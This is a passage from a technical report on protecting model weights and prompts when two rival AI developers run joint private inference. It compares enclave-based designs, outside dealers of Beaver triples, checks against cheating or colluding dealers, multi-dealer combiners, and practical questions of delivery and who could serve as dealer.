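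4. The parties combine the leaves with the stock outside the enclaves, as in Ferret.

For a tree with 8,192 leaves, the receiver's enclave performs only 13 expansions. The parties do the rest on ordinary hardware.

SilentFlow made 10 million transfers in 1.23 seconds on every network tested. On a simulated weak client with a single 500-megahertz core, Ferret took 9.7 seconds on a fast local network and 21.6 seconds on a mobile one. The hardware also differed, since SilentFlow ran on programmable logic built for the task. That hardware probably accounts for most of its advantage on the local network, where sending messages takes little time.

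| Cheetah, image models | Network | With Ferret | With SilentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Local | 500 s | 145 s |
| ResNet-50 | Mobile | 1,013 s | 256 s |
| SqueezeNet | Local | 129 s | 38 s |
| SqueezeNet | Mobile | 285 s | 60 s |

Rivals with servers would gain little from SilentFlow, because Ferret already needs little network traffic. The 340 billion transfers for a long answer would take 11.6 hours at SilentFlow's measured speed, compared with 1.8 hours for Ferret on rented servers.

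SilentFlow tolerates one malicious party while the enclaves make the transfers, but the computation that uses the transfers is secure only against semi-honest parties. Li and colleagues write that inputs remain secure even if an enclave is compromised, because the enclave never receives them. This is false if the attacker has both the seed and the recorded traffic. Both enclaves hold the seed, so an attacker can get it by breaking either one. The initial setup serves any number of later batches, so one leaked seed exposes all the runs that depended on it.

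### TAMI-MPC: fewer rounds for each comparison

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of enclave pair to send fewer messages during the run. A common protocol for comparing 32-bit numbers splits each number into eight four-bit pieces, compares the pieces, and merges the results two at a time in three rounds. TAMI-MPC merges them in one round.

It does this by extending Beaver's idea to products of more than two bits. To multiply three secret bits, the parties mask each bit with its own random bit and open the result. They also need shares of the three masks, their three pairwise products, and the product of all three. That makes seven prepared values, and eight bits would need 255. The enclaves generate these values from their seed, so preparing them adds no network traffic. Several products can safely use the same masked bit.

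Saving rounds could speed up long answers. Finding the largest of 2,000 attention scores takes at least 11 comparisons in a row, and Llama 2 7B does this in each of its 32 layers. Generating 2,000 tokens takes about 640,000 of these comparisons in sequence. With a 10-millisecond round trip, removing two rounds from each comparison would save about three and a half hours.

TAMI-MPC ran BERT-base (about 110 million weights) in 272 seconds on a local network and 380 seconds on a mobile one. BumbleBee took 701 and 2,828 seconds. The comparison did not include token-by-token generation.

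Li and colleagues recognise that masks left in an enclave could reveal the weights, so they discard the sensitive values before the online phase. But as long as the enclaves keep the seed, an attacker who breaks in can regenerate the discarded values.

### Authenticated triples inside the accelerator

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, from October 2026, addresses adversaries who may cheat. Its design, VIGOR-DFA, places a small protected module next to the memory cache of each party's GPU. The two modules check each other's code, agree on a key and draw the same random numbers. They compute c = ab inside the protected area, so the triples are correct from the start and the parties don't need to sacrifice half of them, as they do in SPDZ.

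Every value has three authentication tags modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. A false value passes one check with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁸⁰. Over four billion checks, the probability that any false value passes is at most about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

The GPU is outside the protected area, so a dishonest owner can make it return false results. The module therefore copies or seals the exact bytes it will check before it draws the random coefficients for the check, which prevents the owner from swapping the data afterwards. The module also does not tag any number that the owner submits, because the owner could then make a forged result look valid.

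A dishonest owner could also restart the module from an old state to make it reuse the same masks for a second prompt. To prevent this, the module labels each random number with its session and purpose, and uses it only once. After a restart, it must erase its old keys and agree on new ones.

For BERT-Base, VIGOR-DFA reduces the offline material from 37.6 gigabytes to less than one megabyte. The estimated total time on a local network falls from 43.9 seconds with a dealer to 3.83 seconds. Nearly all the time saved comes from not sending the material. These times come from a performance model based on an earlier semi-honest accelerator, not from a finished chip.

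Across the four models studied, the offline saving ranges from 21.8 to 563 GB per query. The upper figure is evidently for Llama 2 7B, since it is 2.2 times that model's 256 GB of semi-honest keys, the same ratio as for BERT-Base. With three tags, each party's share of a number takes 32 bytes, so a party's shares of all the weights would take 211 GB, more than four times the memory of the GPU in the SIGMA test. The GPU also has to do four times the matrix work, once for the values and once for each of the three sets of tags.

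Unlike the dealer programs above, these modules can work out the inputs. Each module checks opened values of the form x + r and also knows r, so it can calculate x. The paper acknowledges that function secret sharing therefore adds no formal secrecy over evaluating the function directly inside the module. Direct evaluation would also be slightly faster, at 3.82 seconds. A broken module could reveal weights and prompts during the run, without any recording, and the security proof assumes that both modules remain intact.

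In *TEE-Assisted Authenticated MPC for Resource Constrained Edge_Intelligence* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a single enclave makes authenticated triples in advance and then takes no further part, so the inputs never enter it. For a million triples and three recipients, this method was 12.17 times as fast as MASCOT. That is only about twice the speedup that Sun and Makri list for LowGear, which needs no enclave. The enclave must also send the triples to the parties, which would take 317 GB per party for one token of Llama 2 7B, with a 64-bit prime and one tag.

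*Do Not Skip Over the Offline* (2025) reports that researchers have paid less attention to the offline phase than to the online phase. It proposes small security hardware that makes verifiable material.

### Rivals who trust different chip makers

Suppose the model owner trusts only one chip maker and the prompt owner trusts only another. Even if each owner uses an enclave from the maker it trusts, it still depends on the maker it distrusts, because both enclaves contain the same seed.

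*Correlated Randomness Teleportation via Semi-trusted Hardware* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) needs only one enclave and allows for a dishonest maker. If the enclave is on the prompt owner's machine, the model owner sends it a seed, k₁, and the prompt owner gives it another, k₂. The model owner computes its half of the material from k₁ without special hardware. The enclave, which has both seeds, computes the matching half for the prompt owner.

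Lu and colleagues apply this to oblivious transfers, but it would also work for triples. In the earlier example, the model owner expands k₁ into 180, 5 and 99, and the prompt owner expands k₂ into 126 and 26. The enclave computes the only missing value, the prompt owner's share of c, as 50 × 31 − 99, which wraps to 171.

A dishonest enclave could also release wrong values. For oblivious transfers, Lu and colleagues have the enclave supply a hash of each message that the receiver did not choose. The model owner separately sends one hash computed from the hashes of all the messages. The receiver combines the enclave's hashes with those of the messages it holds and compares the result with the model owner's hash. A mismatch shows that the output is wrong, and the model owner doesn't learn which messages the receiver chose. Triples would need a different test, such as SPDZ's sacrifice.

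On a desktop computer, the semi-honest version made 100 million transfers in about one second. At that speed, the 340 billion transfers needed for a long answer would take just under an hour, with almost no network traffic. Lu and colleagues tested small circuits for encryption and hashing, but not neural networks.

The security proof allows the enclave to leak everything it receives, as long as the recipient isn't working with either party. Two rivals may not accept that condition, but they could depend on it less by installing a chip from a maker the model owner trusts in the prompt owner's machine. The prompt owner would cut the enclave's outside connection before giving it k₂. The model owner then relies on the chip's maker to protect k₁, while the prompt owner relies on its control of the network to protect k₂. A dishonest enclave could still make the check fail for certain values of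 k₂, so an aborted run might reveal a little about the seed.

### When one enclave fails

Hardware can also enforce honest behaviour without having to keep secrets. *Aramis*, a technique in *CrypTFlow* (2019), has each party's hardware compute and sign every message of a semi-honest protocol. The other party checks the signatures to confirm that the messages came from the agreed program. This works even if a party can read everything in its own hardware, as long as it can't forge signatures. But the rivals would each have to run their whole online computation on trusted hardware, and they would need another way to make the material.

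| Design | Enclaves | If a computing party can read one enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in an enclave | One | Weights and prompts exposed |
| Otak with three makers | Three per provider | Inputs stay private |
| SilentFlow and TAMI-MPC | One per party | Inputs exposed through the seed and the traffic |
| VIGOR-DFA | One per party | Inputs exposed during the run |
| Lu and colleagues | One | Inputs exposed through the seeds and the traffic |
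| *Aramis* | One per party | Inputs stay private if signatures remain secure |

Even three makers may not be enough if the rivals keep a weight mask for years. An attacker could break one make this year and another later, then combine what it stole. To prevent this in long-running services, Xu and colleagues designed TeeDAO, which splits secrets among enclaves and regularly replaces the shares. For example, three enclaves might hold the mask 50 as 100, 200 and 6, modulo 256. They add random numbers that sum to zero, such as 30, 40 and −70, and get 130, 240 and 192. The new shares still add up to 50, but an attacker can't combine a stolen 100 with them to recover the mask. TeeDAO uses points on random polynomials instead of simple sums, but the principle is the same.

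TeeDAO also removes enclaves when their maker reports a flaw. It needs at least four enclaves to tolerate one that an attacker controls, and at least seven to tolerate two. The enclave types must also fail independently. The prototype used Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, so two of its three types come from the same company.

If the mask A exists only as shares, no single enclave can compute the products c = Ab. Three enclaves could compute them using PUMA's method, in which each sends one number per result. For Llama 2 7B, each enclave would send about 11 megabytes per token. As in PUMA, an attacker would have to read two of the three enclaves at the same time to recover A.

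## An outside dealer between rivals: what it learns and how it could cheat

If two rivals have no chip maker they both trust, they can ask an outside organisation to make the random material. One of the rivals could make it without involving anyone else, but that rival would learn the other's secrets.

### Why neither rival can deal

If the prompt owner acts as the dealer, it knows the mask A on the weights. During the run it receives D = W − A, and adding A gives it the whole model, W. For Llama 2 7B this takes 6.6 billion additions, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

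If the model owner is the dealer, it knows every input mask b and sees e = v − b, so it can recover every vector v. In the first layer, v is a row of the model owner's token table, so the owner can look up the row to find the token.

If the rivals divided the dealer's job, with the model owner picking A and the prompt owner picking b, neither could compute c = Ab alone, because each would lack one of the factors. The model owner can safely know A, as in *PermLLM*, but the prompt owner must not know the masks after the first layer, where the vectors depend on the weights. If it could unmask the vectors that enter and leave a weight matrix of width 4,096, about 4,096 tokens would give it enough equations to solve for the matrix, and three answers of 2,000 tokens would supply them.

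### When the dealer already knows the secrets

In the controller system of Teranishi and Tanaka, the client can safely send the two servers their triples, even though it also has secrets in the computation, because it owns both the controller's parameters and the measurements. If it unmasked the opened values, it would find only its own data. The remaining danger is that the two servers pool their shares. In a test between rivals, no single party owns both the weights and the prompts, so this protection does not apply.

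Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Eject the Impostor*, describe a case closer to that of the rivals, in which a client wants to use a company's secret credit-scoring model on secret customer data. In their protocol AUXILIATOR, the client can make the random material while two servers run by the company do the computing. The client knows all the masks but never sees the masked weights, so it cannot recover the model. However, the client's data is split into shares on those two servers, and a rival would be unlikely to accept the company controlling both. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) calls such arrangements weaker than true distributed trust, because the parties could just as well let the company that controls the machines run the whole application.

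### What an outside dealer sees

Systems in this field commonly assume an outside dealer. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts recent systems into those with two parties, those with two parties and a dealer, and those with three parties. It reports that every two-party system had to find a better way to multiply matrices, and that adding a helper removes this bottleneck.

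The dealer knows every mask and every share of the material. To learn a weight or a prompt, it also needs the differences that the rivals open to each other. The rivals send these over the network, so a dealer that intercepts their traffic can get them without help from either rival. The rivals therefore have to encrypt their connection with keys that the dealer doesn't have.

In *Curl*, Santos, Mouris and colleagues say it would be desirable to rely less on the assumption that the dealer colludes with nobody, but they also explain why researchers keep making it. When two parties prepare private table lookups without a dealer, the known methods send twice as much data for each extra input bit, in one phase or the other. *Curl* shrinks the tables instead.

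### False material

If the dealer hands out shares of c = 15 in the earlier triple, where the correct product is 14, the rivals get 85 for 12 × 7 instead of 84. Beaver's protocol has no check that detects the error. A dealer can use this to rig a test. Multiplying by the last weight matrix produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and an error in one entry of c changes the score of one token. A large enough error makes the model output that token whatever the prompt.

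AUXILIATOR checks a matrix triple against a second one, using a version of SPDZ's sacrifice. Both triples use the same A, so the dealer adds only a second input mask b′ and its product c′. After delivery, the rivals draw a random 40-bit number r, open V = r·b − b′ and compute shares of A·V − r·c + c′, which is zero if both products are correct. A false c passes with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. As in SPDZ2k, the numbers need extra bits during the check, here 40.

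For a matrix of width 4,096, each party sends 4,096 of these longer numbers, or 53 kilobytes. One r is enough for a whole batch. The rivals could also multiply all 2,000 vectors of a long answer by different random coefficients, add up the results, and test the sum against a single extra b′, so the check would need hardly any additional products.

If the dealer fails the check, the rivals can replace it and lose only time, because no weights or prompts have entered the computation yet.

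### Cut-and-choose

In another standard test, the dealer delivers more triples than the rivals need. The rivals open a random sample, check that c = ab for each triple in it, and discard the sample. Opening alone is likely to catch only large-scale cheating. If the rivals open one percent of the triples, a dealer that falsified 300 of them escapes detection about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a dealer that falsified only one escapes 99 percent of the time.

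For the bit triples used in comparisons, Brüggemann and colleagues therefore combine opening with tests of one triple against another. Such a test passes if both triples are correct or both are false. In a simple version, the rivals want to use N triples:

1. The dealer delivers these N and another 2N + 2.
2. The rivals shuffle the extra triples, open two of them and check them.
3. They assign the remaining 2N in pairs, two to each triple they want to use.
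4. They test every triple against both of its partners, which they then discard.

A false triple passes only if both its partners are false, and a correct triple with a false partner sets off the alarm. A dealer that falsifies m of the N triples must therefore falsify exactly 2m of the extra ones and hope that the shuffle puts all of them beside the false triples. Only one of the possible selections does this, so the dealer escapes with probability

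1 / C(2N + 2, 2m),

where C(2N + 2, 2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m items out of 2N + 2. The dealer's best choices are to falsify a single triple or all N. For N = 2²⁰, about a million, its chance is then one in 2.2 trillion. This fits the result that Brüggemann and colleagues cite, which is that two partners per triple are enough at this batch size for a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. With only 1,000 triples in the batch, the dealer would escape once in two million attempts.

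The 170 billion bit triples for a 2,000-token answer would fill about 162,000 batches of this size. More batches don't help the dealer if the rivals check them all before using any, because one failed check exposes it. At 11 bits of traffic per triple, the procedure would take 234 GB. Brüggemann and colleagues instead have the dealer prove in zero knowledge that its products are correct, which takes about one bit of traffic per triple, or 21 GB, but much more computation.

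Shuffling also slows the computation, because it makes the processor wait for memory, as Ferret's scattered table lookups do. *Optimized Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious* presents a way to shuffle without these delays. The paper also reduces the traffic of an earlier three-party protocol from 10 to 7 bits per AND gate.

The rivals must choose the shuffle together, and only after the dealer has delivered the triples. If one rival chose it alone, it could help a colluding dealer by placing the false triples in the same groups. A colluding rival can also defeat the matrix check, because it knows the errors and can adjust its own share to make the result zero. The checks therefore expose a cheating dealer only if it acts without a rival's help.

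Checks can also contain mistakes. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* traces a flaw in one kind of consistency check through a series of protocols whose designers copied it without noticing.

### Collusion

Correct material passes every test, no matter who has a copy of it. If the dealer expands A from a 16-byte seed, it can give the prompt owner the whole model by sending those 16 bytes, even years later, as long as the prompt owner has kept D.

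The dealer can hide the leak in the shares it delivers, because shares are supposed to look random and an encrypted message does too. It could encrypt its seed with a key that the prompt owner knows and deliver the result as two of the prompt owner's 8-byte shares. It would then adjust the model owner's shares so that every triple still satisfied c = Ab. Even if A were truly random and had no seed, the dealer could send all 53 GB of A this way in the material for about 3,100 tokens.

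The rivals can close this channel by choosing their own shares. Each sends the dealer a seed that fixes its shares of the masks, and the model owner's seed also fixes its share of each product. The dealer then sends only the prompt owner's share of each product, and the check would catch any incorrect value. The dealer could still pass information to a rival outside the protocol.

In *PermLLM*, by Zheng and colleagues, the model owner also tells the dealer in advance how the owner will shuffle the values that the user sees. If the dealer passes this secret to the user, the user can put all the values back in place.

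The prompt owner can send D to an honest dealer that never agreed to collude, and the dealer then has everything it needs to compute the weights. Brüggemann and colleagues leave this case out of their security model and cite a proof that full protection against it is impossible with three parties. They add that a client has no reason to send its transcript, since this would endanger its own data. That argument is weaker between rivals, because D contains nothing about the prompts.

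### A dealer that also holds back the result

In SPDZ, a cheating party can see the result and then stop the run before the other party gets it. To prevent this, *Asterisk*, by Karmakar, Koti and colleagues, also has the dealer keep the mask that hides the final output. The dealer releases the mask to everyone only after the parties have checked the computation, so either all of them learn the result or none do. A rival can still stop the run, but only before it knows the result.

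The parties call on the dealer four times, whatever the size of the computation. Text generation would need one release per token if the parties read each token as it appears. A single release at the end is enough if they keep the tokens secret-shared and feed them back into the model in that form.

Karmakar and colleagues assume that the dealer follows the protocol, so they don't check its material. They also prove that no protocol can guarantee this kind of fairness in general if a cheating party may send the dealer everything it has seen. Their dealer also draws the key for the authentication tags, so a rival that gets the key from the dealer can forge tags and change weights unnoticed.

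### Several dealers

The rivals can reduce the risk of collusion by ensuring that no single dealer knows a complete mask. In *Commodity-Based Cryptography*, Beaver (1997) proposed that parties obtain their randomness from several independent servers, much as they would buy a commodity. The servers don't need to communicate or hold any information about one another.

The obvious way to combine two dealers is to add up their triples. For a plain mask this works, since r₁ + r₂ stays secret as long as one of the two numbers does. For products it fails. Take the triple 50, 31 and 14 from one dealer, and 20, 9 and 180 from another, all modulo 256. The sums are a = 70, b = 40 and c = 194, but 70 × 40 wraps to 240. In general,

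(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁,

and the dealers supply only the first two terms. The cross terms, 50 × 9 and 20 × 31, add up to 1,070, which wraps to the missing 46. Neither dealer can compute them without learning the other's numbers.

Published combiners avoid the problem by giving each dealer a different point on a polynomial. Suppose the model owner holds a random 12 and the prompt owner a random 7, and they want shares of the product modulo 101. Each hides its number in a line with a secret, random slope. The model owner uses 12 + 5X and the prompt owner uses 7 + 3X. The rivals then compute shares of the product of the two lines at X = 1, 2 and 3, using material from a different dealer for each point.

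| | Model owner's line | Prompt owner's line | Product modulo 101 (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer 1, X = 1 | 17 | 10 | 69 |
| Dealer 2, X = 2 | 22 | 13 | 84 |
| Dealer 3, X = 3 | 27 | 16 | 28 |

The product of two lines is a parabola, so three points determine it. Its value at X = 0 is three times the first product, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that gives 207 − 252 + 28 = −17, which wraps to 84, the product of 12 and 7. Each rival applies the formula to its own shares without sending anything. Two such products, one for each cross term between the rivals' shares, make a triple.

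If dealer 2 tells the prompt owner everything, the prompt owner learns that the model owner's line passes through 22 at X = 2. A line through that point can start from any number, so the 12 stays secret. Two colluding dealers would reveal two points, which determine the line. The rivals therefore need an honest majority of dealers. With only two dealers, dealt randomness alone cannot protect them if one dealer colludes with a rival.

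The same algebra works for matrices, but every product needs material from three dealers, so the matrix triples for a long answer would grow from 128 GB to at least 384 GB. Catching false values as well requires higher-degree polynomials and more dealers, for example five if one may be corrupt. Comparison keys are harder to combine, because a key for the mask r₁ + r₂ is not the sum of a key for r₁ and a key for r₂.

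### A committee that makes the triples together

Dealers that do communicate can compute the cross terms among themselves. Scholl, Smart and Wood (2017), in *When It's All Just Too Much*, examine how computing parties can hand over the whole offline phase to another group or to a committee of some of their own members. Two rivals would gain nothing by forming a committee from themselves, so they need outsiders.

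Three outsiders could multiply the masks with *PUMA*'s method. They then have to turn three shares into two. Suppose the members hold the mask 50 as 20, 90 and 196, modulo 256. Each splits its share at random and sends one piece to each rival:

| | Share | Piece for the model owner | Piece for the prompt owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Member 2 | 90 | 200 | 146 |
| Member 3 | 196 | 70 | 126 |
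| Sum modulo 256 | 50 | 29 | 21 |

The rivals now hold 29 and 21, which add up to 50, and no committee member knows the mask.

*TaaS* (Smart and Tanguy, 2019) proposes such a committee as a commercial service. The parties choose some of the available cloud providers when they start a computation, and the providers jointly make triples and convert them to the parties' own form of sharing. The two groups communicate with each other in a single round, which is logged on a public ledger.

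For the rivals, who the committee members are matters more than how many there are. As in *PUMA*, any two of the three members can reconstruct all the secrets, which here are the masks. If the same government can compel two of them, the committee is no safer than a single dealer.

### Seeds and one correction

A dealer can send far less than the full material. In Karmakar and colleagues' protocol, the dealer shares a short key with each party, and all but the last party compute their shares from their keys. The last party needs to receive numbers that make the shares add up to the correct total. The dealer sends three numbers per multiplication, including the tags, regardless of how many parties take part. In tests, the protocol produced triples 228 to 288 times as fast as the best protocols without a helper.

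Without tags, two rivals need a single correction per product, the prompt owner's share of c. For the matrix products of a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 7B, with the masks on the weights and the cache kept in place, the savings are large:

| | Full shares | Seeds and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Weight masks | 106 GB | two seeds |
| Vectors for the weights, 2,000 tokens | 69 GB | 22 GB |
| Attention | 82 GB | 19 GB |
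| Total sent to both rivals | 256 GB | 41 GB |

The 41 GB go to one rival and take 14 seconds on a 24-gigabit link. The other rival receives nothing after the seeds.

Seeds barely shrink comparison keys, because a key consists mostly of corrections for each level of its tree, and these can't be expanded from a seed. Both rivals hold the same corrections, so the dealer could send them to one rival, which would forward them to the other, and the two could compare a hash. This would halve the dealer's traffic, but each rival would still need terabytes of data for a long answer.

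### Drives, identities and deletion

Sending the estimated 9.1 TB of SIGMA keys for a 2,000-token answer would take nearly three days over the 305-megabit-per-second link in SIGMA's long-distance test. Writing them to a hard disk at 250 megabytes per second would take ten hours, so sending the disk by courier could be faster. A test with 100 long answers would need about 900 TB per rival, or 38 drives of 24 TB each.

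Another advantage of drives is that the dealer needs no network connection. Without one, it cannot receive D or secretly send out a seed over the internet.

The drives need protection in transit. If the model owner copies the prompt owner's drive on the way, it has both halves of every mask and can read the prompts without the dealer's help. The dealer should encrypt each drive and send the key separately, after the drive has arrived.

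Online delivery has a similar weakness, since one rival could pose as the other and ask for its half. The rivals can prevent this even if the dealer keeps no customer records. Each picks a secret number, and they label their joint order with the hashes of both numbers. The dealer then gives each half only to someone who shows the number that produces its hash.

Nobody can prove that a dealer has deleted its masks, because a copy may exist somewhere else. An enclave can sign a statement that its program erased a key, but the statement is only as trustworthy as the enclave. The rivals can get better protection by having the dealer's machine destroyed before the model owner sends D. They can have the dealer make all the material for a test on a machine without a network, check the material, and destroy the machine while both of them watch. When the model owner then sends D, no complete copy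 of the masks exists unless somebody smuggled one out earlier.

This plan conflicts with keeping one weight mask for years, because the dealer needs A to make each new product. The rivals would have to decide in advance how many tokens the test will use and start again with a new A when the products run out.

### What the order reveals

To make matrix triples, the dealer must know the size of every matrix. An order for Llama 2 7B would list 32 identical groups of matrices with sides of 4,096 and 11,008, followed by a matrix with a side of 32,000. This reveals the number of layers, the width and the vocabulary size. Systems such as SIGMA and Asterisk reveal even more, since their dealers need the whole sequence of operations. The rivals already know the architecture, but a developer may not want to tell an outsider.

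If the parties ordered ordinary triples, the dealer would see only the total number, from which it could still estimate the number of weights. But each party would again need the 330 TB of random material that matrix triples avoid.

As a compromise, the rivals can cut all matrices into square tiles of 4,096 × 4,096 and fill the gaps with zeros. Llama 2 7B then needs 424 tiles, and the dealer sees only identical orders. The weight mask grows by 8 percent, and the corrections grow by 25 percent, from 11.1 to 13.9 MB per token. The rivals could also hide the model's exact size by ordering 500 tiles.

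If the rivals order material while the model is running, the dealer also learns the length of each answer and the time each token takes. The dealer can work out the position of every token from the amount of attention material ordered, which grows with the text. The rivals can hide all this by ordering material for the maximum length in advance.

### Who could be the dealer

Karmakar and colleagues propose the US Securities and Exchange Commission as the dealer for dark pools, which are private exchanges where large investors hide their orders. They propose a bank as the dealer for matching its own clients' trades. Both institutions already oversee or arrange the trades and have a reputation to lose.

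For two AI developers in the same country, the closest equivalent would be a national regulator. The checks would catch false material, and a regulator that delivered any would be easy to blame. Collusion is the greater worry, because a regulator may have legal powers over both companies. If it can order the prompt owner to hand over D, it can compute the weights without breaking into any system. If the developers are in different countries, neither country's regulator would be a neutral dealer.

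A neutral state has less reason to favour either rival, but it may want the model for itself, and its intelligence service may be able to get D from the prompt owner's machines. It could also yield to pressure from a larger ally. If three states with different allies acted as the three dealers in the combiner above, two of them would have to collude to betray the rivals. False material from one dealer could still delay a test, so the rivals would want replacements ready.

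Many members share formal control of an international body, but this does not by itself protect a seed that one employee can copy. Splitting the mask among three of its departments would help little if they share a building, a system administrator and a director. The body would do better to appoint three separate institutions and supervise them.

An organisation that evaluates AI models has the skills to be the dealer, and it may already work with both developers. If it also wrote the test prompts, it is the prompt owner and cannot be the dealer, for the reason given at the start. An evaluator with no prompts of its own may still depend on one developer for money or access to models. Such an evaluator could instead check the dealer's code and watch the delivery without holding a mask.

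Cloud companies could serve on the committee that Smart and Tanguy describe, and they have the machines to make terabytes of keys quickly. But several large cloud companies develop their own models or have invested in developers, so they may be rivals themselves. A committee member that also hosts the prompt owner's servers would have access to both D and its part of the mask.

A facility run jointly by the two rivals relies on their distrust of each other. Each would send its own staff, inspect the machine and the dealer program, and search everyone who leaves. False material would still have to pass the checks. To collude, a rival would have to get a seed out while the other's staff watched, but a seed is only 16 bytes, short enough to write on a scrap of paper or memorize. The rivals can make this harder by having the model owner bring A on a drive filled with truly random numbers. No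 short seed can reproduce these, so a thief would have to carry out up to 53 GB.

Rivals who trust such a facility could also run the whole model there. As with an enclave, this would be much faster, but a single theft would expose the weights and prompts directly.
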